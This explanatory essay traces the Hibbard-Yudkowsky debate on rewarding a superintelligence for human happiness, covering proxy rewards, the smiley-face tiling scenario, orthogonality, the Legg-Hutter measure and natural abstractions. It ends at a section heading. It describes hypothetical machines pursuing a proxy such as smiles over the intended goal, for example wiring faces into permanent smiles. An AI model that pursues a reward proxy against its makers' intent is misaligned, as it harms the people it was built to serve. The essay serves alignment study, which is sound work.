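# Would a superintelligence understand human happiness, and would it then pursue it?

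## Hibbard's proposal and the three questions it raises

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that is far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, have argued for two decades about what such a machine would do if its makers rewarded it for making people happy. It might misunderstand happiness, or it might understand happiness perfectly well and still pursue something else. The researchers have often treated these two worries as one.

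Much of the argument goes back to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard proposed that engineers build machines with an innate love of all humans. Yudkowsky objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) that such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

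### The 2001 design

Hibbard expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years and wanted a way to make them safe. A familiar approach was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, a set of rules from 1942, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought such rules were hopeless because laws are always ambiguous and somebody has to use judgement in applying them. He did not like the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also thought that expert systems, which are programs that run on hand-written rules, had not worked as a way to build intelligence. In his view, intelligence needs learning, and learning needs values that strengthen some behaviours and weaken others, as food and pain do for an animal. He called such values emotions in humans, and the emotion he wanted machines to have was love.

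In Hibbard's proposal, engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire (permanently fix) what these machines have learned into more intelligent machines as the source of reward. In those machines, behaviour that makes people happy grows stronger, and behaviour that makes them unhappy grows weaker. Hibbard also wanted the machines to learn to predict how happy people will be, much as investors already used learning programs to predict the prices of securities. These predictions could themselves serve as rewards, alongside predictions of health and wealth.

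Hibbard saw some of the hazards himself. If a machine maximises average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people may serve its goal. For example, if three people score 9, 8 and 1 on a ten-point scale, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. Hibbard preferred to model the machine on a mother, who values each child and gives the most attention where a child needs it most. He also thought it risky for a machine to want human company, since people may prefer to be alone, and suggested that it should instead value people's wanting to be with it. More generally, he held that machines must have no values in their own interest, because their thoughts would be beyond human comprehension and nobody could resolve a conflict between the machine's interests and people's.

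### The 2004 revision

Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard replaced the frozen recogniser with one that keeps learning. He reasoned that intelligent machines would make the world change faster, so a fixed ability to recognise humans and their happiness would become unsafe.

The new design has two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and human agreement with its judgements reinforces it. The second learns how to act in the world, and is reinforced by whatever the first currently recognises as happiness. Hibbard compared this with ordinary human life, in which people respond to one another's expressions and go on learning to read them. The design is circular because the only people whose agreement counts are those the system already recognises as people, so the first set has to start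 out roughly right.

The revision also counts people after they die, at the lowest possible value. In the example above, the average then falls from 6 to about 5.7 when the third person dies, so the machine gains nothing from the death. Unhappiness is weighted more heavily than happiness, to direct effort to those who are worse off. Only the happiness of all humans may reinforce the machine's outward behaviour, though accuracy of prediction may reinforce its internal learning. Hibbard left the details to politics. He expected that otherwise corporations would build machines that value profit, and governments would build machines that value political and military power.

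In *Re: Two draft papers*, written during an email exchange about a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, Hibbard (2006) repudiated the hard-wired recognition in his earlier version. He added that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. He was not sure that hard-wiring had to end badly. A superintelligence might work out that people would be happier in other physical forms, and then modify itself to keep recognising them as human. But if the plan relied on that, he saw no reason not to let the recogniser keep learning from the start.

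### Rewards, beliefs and goals

Both designs use reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, described this as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. The reward defines what the machine seeks, and the learning method finds out how to get it. He insisted that reinforcement learning is the name of a problem rather than a particular algorithm. In his June email he counted evolution as an instance, with survival and reproduction as the reward for a mutation, and science as another, with experiments rewarding theories that predict well. He could therefore propose a safe motive for machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

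In the usual notation the learner tries to maximise a total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away carries about a thousandth of the weight of a reward now; with γ at 0.99 it carries about nine tenths. Hibbard wanted powerful machines to give heavy weight to the long term, so that they would not buy immediate pleasure at the cost of later misery. In his 2001 design each r comes out of the hard-wired recogniser. Happiness itself appears nowhere in the formula. The machine maximises a reading of happiness, and everything depends on how good the reading is.

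The recogniser is a classifier, a procedure that determines whether a case falls under a concept. Concepts such as "tree" or "happy" are abstractions, which summarise many cases by keeping what matters for prediction and dropping the rest. An abstraction is reliable if it still sorts cases as people would when the cases are new or chosen to mislead.

A capable machine also has a world model, the part that represents how things are and predicts what will follow from an action. Hibbard called this a "simulation model" and thought a brain could learn one by getting rewards for accurate predictions. A world model can contain the fact that a certain joke will make a certain person laugh, but that knowledge alone won't lead the machine to tell the joke. The machine also needs a preference among outcomes, which theorists often write as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number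 that the system tries to maximize. Yudkowsky (2015) argued in *The Value Loading Problem* that a utility function contains information that the system's beliefs do not.

A terminal goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. Most people want money as a means, but want some of the things it buys for their own sake. Terminal goals are easy to confuse with reward, which is a number the system receives during training. The trained system may or may not end up pursuing what the reward measured. The reward may also have measured only a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want. Smiles are a useful proxy for happiness because the two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other.

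### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky's objection concerns this gap. Oxford University Press published his chapter in July 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic). The chapter's draft is dated 31 August 2006, though Hibbard was already replying to an earlier draft that June. Yudkowsky imagined engineers training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might put a tiny picture of a smiley face into the same category as a smiling person. A superintelligence that takes its reward from that network, and can build anything out of molecules, may end up tiling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces.

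In Yudkowsky's 2015 version of the story, the system at first makes living people smile, and its makers take this as experimental confirmation that the method works. The trouble starts only once the system is capable enough to manufacture smiles in bulk, and its makers could not have predicted this from the earlier tests.

Yudkowsky (2006) still objected after the 2004 revision. In an email under *Re: Two draft papers*, he replaced the molecular smiles with molecular loudspeakers that chirp their approval of the machine's definition of happiness, and said he saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He had a point about the structure, because both designs base reward on an outward sign, a happy expression in 2001 and an expression of agreement in 2004. Hibbard thought the objection absurd on a separate point, because he did not believe a superintelligence would mistake a loudspeaker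 for a person.

### Three separate questions

During the same exchange Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to choose. Was he predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness? It was a fair demand, but the alternatives are too coarse, because a machine can be unfriendly in more than one way. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Would the system represent happiness accurately?
2. Would its goal refer to that representation, or to a proxy?
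3. Would it act on the goal when other aims compete?

Accuracy here means agreeing with people about which cases count as happiness. Noticing that two things differ is not enough, since any camera can register that a smiley face and a human face are different images. Yudkowsky suggested the wording "in the same way humans do" to describe how the machine would classify, and Hibbard agreed that it was better than his own. They still disagreed about whether a superintelligence would classify this way. Hibbard, and later the AI researcher Shane Legg, argued that it could not be so poor at forming concepts as to fail, while Yudkowsky thought that examples alone leave a concept's boundary open.

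A machine could have the concept right and still pursue something else. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky granted for the sake of argument that Hibbard had taught a machine to recognise human smiles without error. He wrote that it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The fault lies in having smiles as the goal. The hard-wired design of 2001 is open to a second version of this problem. A superintelligence built on it would hold two representations of happiness, the one its simpler predecessors learned and a far better one in its own world model. Only the old one is connected to the reward. The machine might know more about happiness than any psychologist, but it would be rewarded for using that knowledge only so far as it helped produce readings that the old recogniser scores highly.

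Hibbard tried to rule out competing aims by forbidding self-interested values and making happiness the sole value behind outward behaviour. This works only if the machine has one aim, but his 2001 proposal also allowed health and wealth as values. A painful operation may improve a patient's health while making the patient miserable for months. The machine then has to rank its aims, and an accurate idea of happiness does not include that ranking.

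Suppose a cook in a care home can tell which residents enjoyed lunch and which are only being polite. The home pays her a bonus for good scores on a monthly questionnaire, and the bonus is all she cares about. She serves cake on the day the forms go round and thin soup for the rest of the month. She knew to serve cake because she understands perfectly well what the residents like. Now suppose instead that she sincerely wants them to be happy, but she also wants to keep her job, and the manager has cut the food budget. The residents get soup again, though another cook with the same knowledge and the same wish might fight the manager and win.

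All of these cooks know the same things about the residents. So a cook can know what makes people happy without wanting them to be happy, and she can want them to be happy without putting their happiness first. One possible case of each kind is enough to show this, for machines as well as cooks, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Positions differ widely on how far the later questions stay open once the answer to the first is yes. The orthogonality thesis, at one end, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any terminal goal. Others think that real understanding narrows what a mind will pursue, or that engineers can turn a well-learned concept into the goal itself, and *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* counts the smiling faces among the fallacies of its title. The philosopher Colin Allen made a more practical complaint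 in a comment printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chapter that covers the same ground. Allen wrote that Yudkowsky asks his readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine but gives them no clue how it comes about. Allen expected the risks to depend on the route, because a machine that engineers build out of explicit, top-down reasoning may fail in different ways from one that grows out of implicit, bottom-up processes.

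## The case that superintelligence brings reliable human concepts

In a 2006 reply, Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario contradicts itself. The machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and tile it with tiny smiley faces, yet too unintelligent to tell those faces from human ones. He wrote that even the simple neural networks of the time could learn the difference, and that face recognition systems were already good at picking out particular people in surveillance video.

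One answer is that these abilities may sit in different parts of the machine. In the 2001 design, a superintelligence does the planning, while a frozen component produced by simpler machines does the recognising. But Hibbard thought that once anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognisers that read faces, voices and body language more accurately than people do. That is plausible for ordinary faces, but it is less clear what accuracy would mean for objects that nobody has ever had to classify.

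Hibbard made a broader argument in his emails of June 2006. People agree about most classifications and rely on this agreement to communicate. If reinforcement learning is enough to produce both human intelligence and a superintelligent machine, then the machine should classify things within the range of human consensus. He allowed that some cases are ambiguous and that no machine would match every person's verdict, but he thought people agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human, and that a molecular smiley face does not. He added that if reinforcement learning cannot produce a machine that intelligent, the machine is no threat.

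Hibbard wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. His 2004 design meets this condition, but the reward is then partly responsible for a result he credited to intelligence. An intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with astrologers would learn to classify people by star sign. Showing that intelligence itself brings human concepts requires an argument without this condition, and Shane Legg offered one two years later.

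### Legg's comment

Legg had worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, he agreed that wiring up a machine to maximise happy faces was a bad idea, because that goal is too shallow to reflect what the designers intend. He said he would have to read more of Hibbard to understand his position, but he agreed with what he saw as its underlying idea, that the ability to form reliable deep abstractions is the key to intelligence, or at least a key.

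Legg argued that a superintelligent machine must have deep abstractions. Ideal mathematical learners form abstractions because they compress their data, and in the brain the layered structure of the neocortex seems to produce them. Also, under his own definition of intelligence, nothing can be highly intelligent without deep abstractions. A superintelligence that had been given happy faces as its goal might still cover the planet with them, but it would not be confusing a smiling face with a happy person. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. He meant the argument to apply to powerful abstractions in general, not only to human matters such as faces and happiness.

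Legg agrees with Yudkowsky that a machine whose goal is to produce smiles would do so, however well it understands people. He denies only that a machine whose goal really is happiness would make smiles by mistake. Yudkowsky answers that the right way to classify new cases is not a fact about the data, so intelligence could not find it there.

Another reader of the thread asked why a superintelligence would form our concepts if it did not care about the things we value. The reader wrote that even a superintelligence has limits and has to choose what to think about. Whether this is a good objection depends on what Legg meant by intelligence.

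### Compression and the Legg-Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with a familiar kind of test question, which asks for the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor.

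Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A random string of the same length almost always has a very high K, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight of 2^(−K). Every extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. The learner discards hypotheses that the data contradict and predicts with the rest, in proportion to their weights. This is the core of Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff began to publish in 1964. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) names it among the foundations of Legg and Hutter's work.

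A learner of this kind would form abstractions because they save space. If it had to store ten thousand photographs of faces, it could store every pixel of every picture, but it would need much less space to store one general description of a face and then, for each photograph, only how that face differs from the description. The general description is an abstraction, and it also helps the learner guess the hidden half of a face it has never seen.

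Legg and Hutter build their measure of intelligence out of the same weights. An agent, π, takes actions in an environment, μ, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so there is no need for a discount factor like the γ in Hibbard's setting. The agent's intelligence is

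Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the limit on reward. For example, an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8. An agent that expects to collect 0.6 there gains 0.075 from it. The same performance in an environment of 10 bits adds only about 0.0006.

Agents do well on this measure by finding structure. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can move up or down and gets a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. An agent that keeps statistics only on single moves never finds this pattern, but one that also tracks the previous move finds it quickly and collects the reward. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible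 score. It weighs every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K.

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't specify a goal. The goal is "implicitly defined by the environment", because the environment determines when rewards arrive. If a simulated world rewards smiles, changing one line of its program could make it reward frowns instead. The two programs are almost equally long, so the measure gives the two worlds almost equal weight, and a highly intelligent agent must do well in both. In either world, it has to learn what makes people smile. This is why Legg could say that a superintelligence would understand happiness while conceding that it might want something else.

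Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence partly supports the concern that a superintelligence might not pay attention to happiness. They describe an environment full of complicated relationships in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does, so it loses nothing by ignoring them. A machine therefore has a reason to learn about happiness only where happiness affects its reward. In practice it often will, because a machine that works among people has to predict what its programmers, its customers and the police will do, and their moods affect their actions.

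Legg's argument has two weaker points. The first is that Υ gives less weight to more complex environments. A world with people in it is surely far more complex than chess, so it adds almost nothing to Υ, and an agent could be very bad at dealing with people and still score close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans may not score especially well themselves, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. If some of our concepts come from that specialisation, a general learner will need a lot of data about people before it shares them. Legg can reply that a general learner would get the data, and that Hutter proved AIXI converges to the best possible performance wherever a general agent can.

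A more serious difficulty is that the measure depends only on behaviour. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works internally, so a high score shows that it acts as if it had the right abstractions, but not whether it has them. An ideal compressor also doesn't need the abstractions people use. K counts the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run, so the shortest program that reproduces the photographs, and everything else the learner has observed, might be a simulation of physics with no general description of a face. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but objects to starting from Occam's razor.

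### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, took up this difficulty in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He imagined a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, and in that sense contain everything there is to know about human values, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. Likewise, a molecular model of a forest would contain trees only as arrangements of molecules. Yet real neural networks trained to predict, without labels for trees, often develop something as simple as a single neuron that responds to trees. Wentworth concluded that predictive power alone cannot explain this.

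He explained the rest of it by the networks' limited capacity. The exact position of every molecule in a tree makes no detectable difference from across a field, because the random motion of the air in between wipes it out, but the tree's height and species do make a difference. On this account, an abstraction is a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away, which is a tiny part of all the information about it. Only an unlimited simulator could keep every detail. A real system has to keep the summary and drop the rest, and any other system with limited capacity will be under pressure to keep much the same summary.

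In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many different kinds of minds converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the ones humans use, and the third is that they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance. He gave the example of a water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles. Six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

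Wentworth's telephone theorem concerns the third claim. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours, so any influence on something distant has to pass through everything in between. As the distance grows, all information is lost except what each stage passes on almost perfectly. For instance, suppose Anna gets a job she badly wanted and rings her brother, who tells their mother, who tells a neighbour. Anna's pulse and the exact pitch of her voice are lost by the second conversation, but the news that she is happy about a job may reach the neighbour.

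Wentworth also argues from how babies learn words. They learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide all possible million-bit images into apples and everything else, and a learner that treated them all as equally likely would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies must therefore start with a short list of possible meanings. He thinks this list comes from the world, because only some groupings summarise anything useful. But the evidence would also fit a list that comes from human brains, in which case a machine might have a different one.

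### Natural latents

The most precise version of the hypothesis so far is a theorem about translation between minds. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, introduces the idea with an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines then contain all the information that the two pictures share and nothing else.

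*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes this precise. Alice and Bob now observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make all the same predictions about them. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, Λ, a quantity that neither observes directly. A latent variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** Λ makes the parts independent. For anyone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
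- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to recover Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after someone has seen X₁, and ε is a small error.

The temperature of a gas is a good example. Two well-separated chunks of gas in a container have molecules in different positions, but measuring either chunk gives the temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, learning about the molecules in one chunk doesn't help them predict the molecules in the other.

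The theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee without knowing how Bob thinks. She assumes only that his latent variable satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains the connection between the parts. Her own latent variable is then certain to be a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it can be worked out from either part alone, so it consists of information that X₁ and X₂ share. All such information has to go through Bob's latent variable, so his must contain hers. Conversely, Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂, so Alice can only have a guarantee that covers both choices if hers is recoverable from each of them.

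For example, suppose a coin comes up heads 70% of the time, but Alice and Bob don't know this. They watch two batches of 1,000 flips. Each batch will have around 700 heads, and rarely fewer than 670 or more than 730. Alice thinks in terms of the coin's bias. For someone who knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds. Alice can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either batch alone, so redundancy holds as long as she accepts an approximate figure. Bob has never thought of bias, and predicts the second batch from a complete list of the flips in the first. This is clumsy, but anyone can get Alice's concept from his list by counting the heads, even though they couldn't reconstruct the list from the bias.

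Wentworth and Lorell calculate how the errors add up when the conditions hold only roughly. In their example, a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 is tossed in two batches. Someone who has seen only one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other has more heads or more tails, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which either majority is plausible. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. So a small failure of redundancy damages the translation only slightly.

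If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's, so they effectively share the same concept. This is close to what Legg's argument needs, because it holds however strange Bob's mind is. But the concept must meet the conditions for a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell say that for some parts of the world no natural latent exists, even approximately.

### Does happiness meet the conditions?

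Here happiness is the latent variable, and faces, speech and choices are the parts of the world. Happiness seems at first to do badly on redundancy, because a single observation can leave most of the uncertainty in place. Suppose a woman is happy on half of all days. If someone glances at her face, the chance that she is smiling is 90% on a happy day and 30% on an unhappy one, because she is polite. Before the glance, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she is happy that day. Afterward, about 0.7 bits remain on average.

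Twenty glances are much better. If an observer calls the day happy whenever he sees a smile in at least 13 of them, he will be wrong only about once in a thousand days. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping die rolls, because two batches of 500 give much better error bounds than 1,000 single rolls. Twenty remarks might be as reliable as twenty glances, in which case her face and her speech would each be enough to tell whether she is happy.

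All this assumes that the glances are independent once her happiness is fixed. If she has guests on some days and smiles all day whatever she feels, more glances will not help. Mediation fails too, because her face and her speech now also both depend on whether she has company. An observer can recover from both how cheerful she is acting. In such data, the best candidate for a natural latent is the show of happiness, which is the sort of proxy that Hibbard's critics worried about.

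Her choices help to separate the two, since she may smile at the guests but never invite them again. But people also choose things that make them miserable, out of duty or addiction, so choices are not enough to identify happiness either. The length of time also matters, because the common factor in an hour's observations is a mood, while over a decade it is something more like contentment with life. Hibbard wanted his machines to care about the long term, so he would want them to use the decade of observations.

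A superintelligence would have all this evidence at once, along with brain scans and everything that people have written about how they feel. It could very likely tell a polite woman from a happy one. But that would require an accurate model of people, which is Legg's original claim, and the theorem adds little support in this case. Wentworth and Lorell's own examples are gases, coins, dice and simple random processes, none of which involve people hiding how they feel.

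In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems, including neural networks that learn to predict, would end up with a simple representation of human values. One objection is that values are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replied that trees are an evolutionary jumble too, but "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thought "human" was one as well, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. His largest doubt was whether what holds for a thing also holds for its properties, but he also had significant doubt about whether natural abstraction was the right way to think about the topic at all. He gave a much lower chance that training would then use the representation.

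He later corrected a reader who had repeated the figure. He remembered the 70% as applying to the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and he now put at least 85% on those being natural abstractions. He was less certain about values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. The 2020 text does say "human values", so he had narrowed the claim, but the distinction is sensible. Happiness is something people care about, so the higher estimate covers it. How much happiness should count against freedom or honesty is a question about values, and two cultures could share the concept of happiness and still answer it differently.

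### Gaps in the mathematics

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner critiqued the research programme in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). Wentworth acknowledged one large gap himself when the host of AXRP asked him which kinds of agents were supposed to converge. He said that the mathematics did not yet address the question. The telephone theorem describes how information spreads through a world, but it does not imply that a learner in that world will pick up the information that spreads furthest.

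He also explained why good performance does not guarantee that a system uses natural abstractions. A system could scramble its input and unscramble it at the output, with only noise in between, and still perform perfectly. This is a problem for Legg, whose measure would give such a system a perfect score. Wentworth expects training to favour strategies that still work when the data change a little, and those strategies to use natural abstractions. This could be true of some training methods and not others.

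Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does concern learners, but it fills only part of the gap because it assumes two learners who already make the same predictions and have divided the world into the same parts. They also give an intuitive argument, which they do not prove, for why learners might converge. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest piece of information that every part contains, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input.

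Their work has also had a setback. The 2025 theorem uses what they call deterministic natural latents, which each part fixes almost completely. Many everyday concepts look more like a looser, stochastic kind, where each part only has to be as informative about the latent variable as all the parts together. In a note on the background to the paper, they wrote that the stochastic kind gives much less satisfying guarantees of stability, but that they had recently proved that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now opens with a notice that one step of the proof was invalid and that they could not repair it, but that they found a new proof a year later. The translation theorem has its own proof and does not depend on either attempt, but whether a stochastic latent guarantees a deterministic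 one affects how many real concepts the theorem is likely to cover.

### Would a superintelligence think in alien terms?

The remaining worry is specific to superintelligence. An ontology is the set of basic things a mind uses to describe the world. Ours includes people, chairs and moods. A powerful enough machine might have only quantum fields in its ontology, because they give better predictions. People who raise this worry do not usually expect anyone to simulate the world this way. They use the extreme case to find out what would go wrong if a machine's concepts had nothing in common with ours.

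A superintelligence seems at first not to need the human concept of happiness, because it could answer any question about what people mean by "happy" by simulating a person and reading off the answer. Suppose its makers train it to predict a wise philosopher's judgements, and it gets every one right. It does this with a calculation about physical fields, which could be tracking her beliefs or the sound waves in the part of the room where she sits. Both give the same results while she is there to be predicted, but they may differ once the machine works on its own, in situations she never considered and with nobody to correct it.

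One reply is that a machine learning to predict books has to get from fields to words millions of times, for many writers in many rooms. Calculations that depend on one patch of air would get most of those predictions wrong. This makes the sound-wave case unlikely, but it doesn't rule out subtler mistakes that never showed up in training.

Another reply uses the translation theorem. A complete description of the fields explains the connection between someone's face and her choices, so it satisfies mediation. If happiness is a natural latent over those parts, it must be a function of the description. But the theorem puts no limit on how complicated that function is, and a concept that takes an impractical amount of computation to extract is not much use as a goal. In 2020, Wentworth made the same observation about his molecular model.

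The case then depends on how limited a superintelligence would be. Wentworth expects that humans could use even a machine's unfamiliar concepts, just as people who have never seen snow recognise it as a distinct thing when they first encounter it. He makes an exception for truly enormous hardware, which could handle abstractions that don't fit in a human brain. This exception is a problem for the case, because a machine that can rebuild the galaxy might well have such hardware. Mach
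ines' concepts might become more like ours as their abilities approach ours, then less like ours as they surpass us, much as physics moved from everyday ideas of force and motion to quantum mechanics.

Still, physicists kept their old concepts when they got better ones. General relativity reduces to Newton's gravity when gravity is weak and things move slowly, and engineers still use Newton's version. Wentworth and Lorell propose natural latents as a way to predict which concepts will survive such a change of theory. Even a galaxy-sized computer would have to summarise, because it cannot track every particle of a world that contains it. Its summaries could be much finer than ours, perhaps with forty kinds of contentment where we have one word, but it would still need to know which of them people mean when they say they are happy.

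## The case that happiness has no single boundary to learn

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that a machine would not know which things people mean by a word just because it was more intelligent. He accepted that a superintelligence would notice the difference between a molecular smiley face and a smiling person. But to classify a new image, the machine has to decide whether the image falls inside a concept's boundary, and the answer depends on which concept its makers had in mind.

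Suppose engineers show a machine pictures of three smiles, labeled positive, and of some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labeled negative. The machine later becomes a superintelligence and encounters molecular smiley faces. It could classify these as positive or negative, and either choice would fit every example the engineers gave it. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 bits, but none of those bits is a label, so the engineers had to add one based on their own idea of a smile.

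### The tank detector

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story that is probably a legend. The US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half perfectly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it does no better than chance. The network has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days.

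Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source for the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions. In some the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in others it picks up the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The essay concludes that the story probably grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls it a legend.

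Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a similar but better-sourced story in 2011. A friend in Italy had trained a machine to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the two sets differed in the notes in one bottom corner of the page. His friend checked and told him that the machine was using this difference.

The logic of the tank story holds whether or not the story is true, though the story is no evidence of how often such failures happen. The network passed the researchers' test because the test photographs came from the same days as the training photographs. Success on one set of cases gives a statistical guarantee only for new cases from the same source. In an email to Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky added that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way. He also pointed out that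 someone who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photographs and labels, and then been dismayed to find that the network had learned to detect tanks.

He is right about a network trained only on the photographs. A planet-sized network also trained on military history might infer that an army cares more about tanks than clouds, but it would infer this from the military history, not the photographs.

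### Counting the concepts

Labeled examples can leave several concepts possible. Suppose a machine describes every object by whether it has the shape of a smile, whether it is alive, and whether it is microscopic. These three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A concept includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. The engineers label six of the kinds. They mark a smiling person as positive, and a smiling statue, a frowning person, a boat, a bacterium and a speck of dust as negative. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so six labels leave 4 of the 256, which differ only on the two kinds of object that the engineers never considered.

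| Concept that fits all six labels | Smile-shaped cluster of living cells | Molecular smiley face |
|---|---|---|
| Smile-shaped and alive | yes | no |
| Smile-shaped, alive and not microscopic | no | no |
| Smile-shaped, and alive or microscopic or both | yes | yes |
| Smile-shaped, and alive or microscopic but not both | no | yes |

The engineers want a smile to be alive and not microscopic. A learner that prefers simple rules will choose "smile-shaped and alive". It will reject Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces, but it might fill the galaxy with smiling clusters of cells. If the engineers had forgotten about statues as well, eight concepts would fit, and the simplest would be "smile-shaped", which includes the molecular smiley faces.

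Real images can be sorted in far more ways. With 65,536 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. As with Wentworth's babies and apples, no learner could see enough examples to rule out all but one of those ways.

Learners get around this with an inductive bias, which is a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, uses the example of good days for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind can each take two values, so there are 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 ways to sort them into good and bad. A learner that considers only rules that fix some features and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid", has just 109 rules to choose from. If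 each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules, seven examples are enough.

But this learner can never learn "sunny or warm", because no rule on its list expresses it. A learner that considers all 16,777,216 possible concepts can represent any of them, but it can't generalise. For any kind of day it hasn't seen, half of the concepts that fit the data so far include it and half exclude it, so the learner needs something besides the data to choose between them.

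### Boundaries that depend on values

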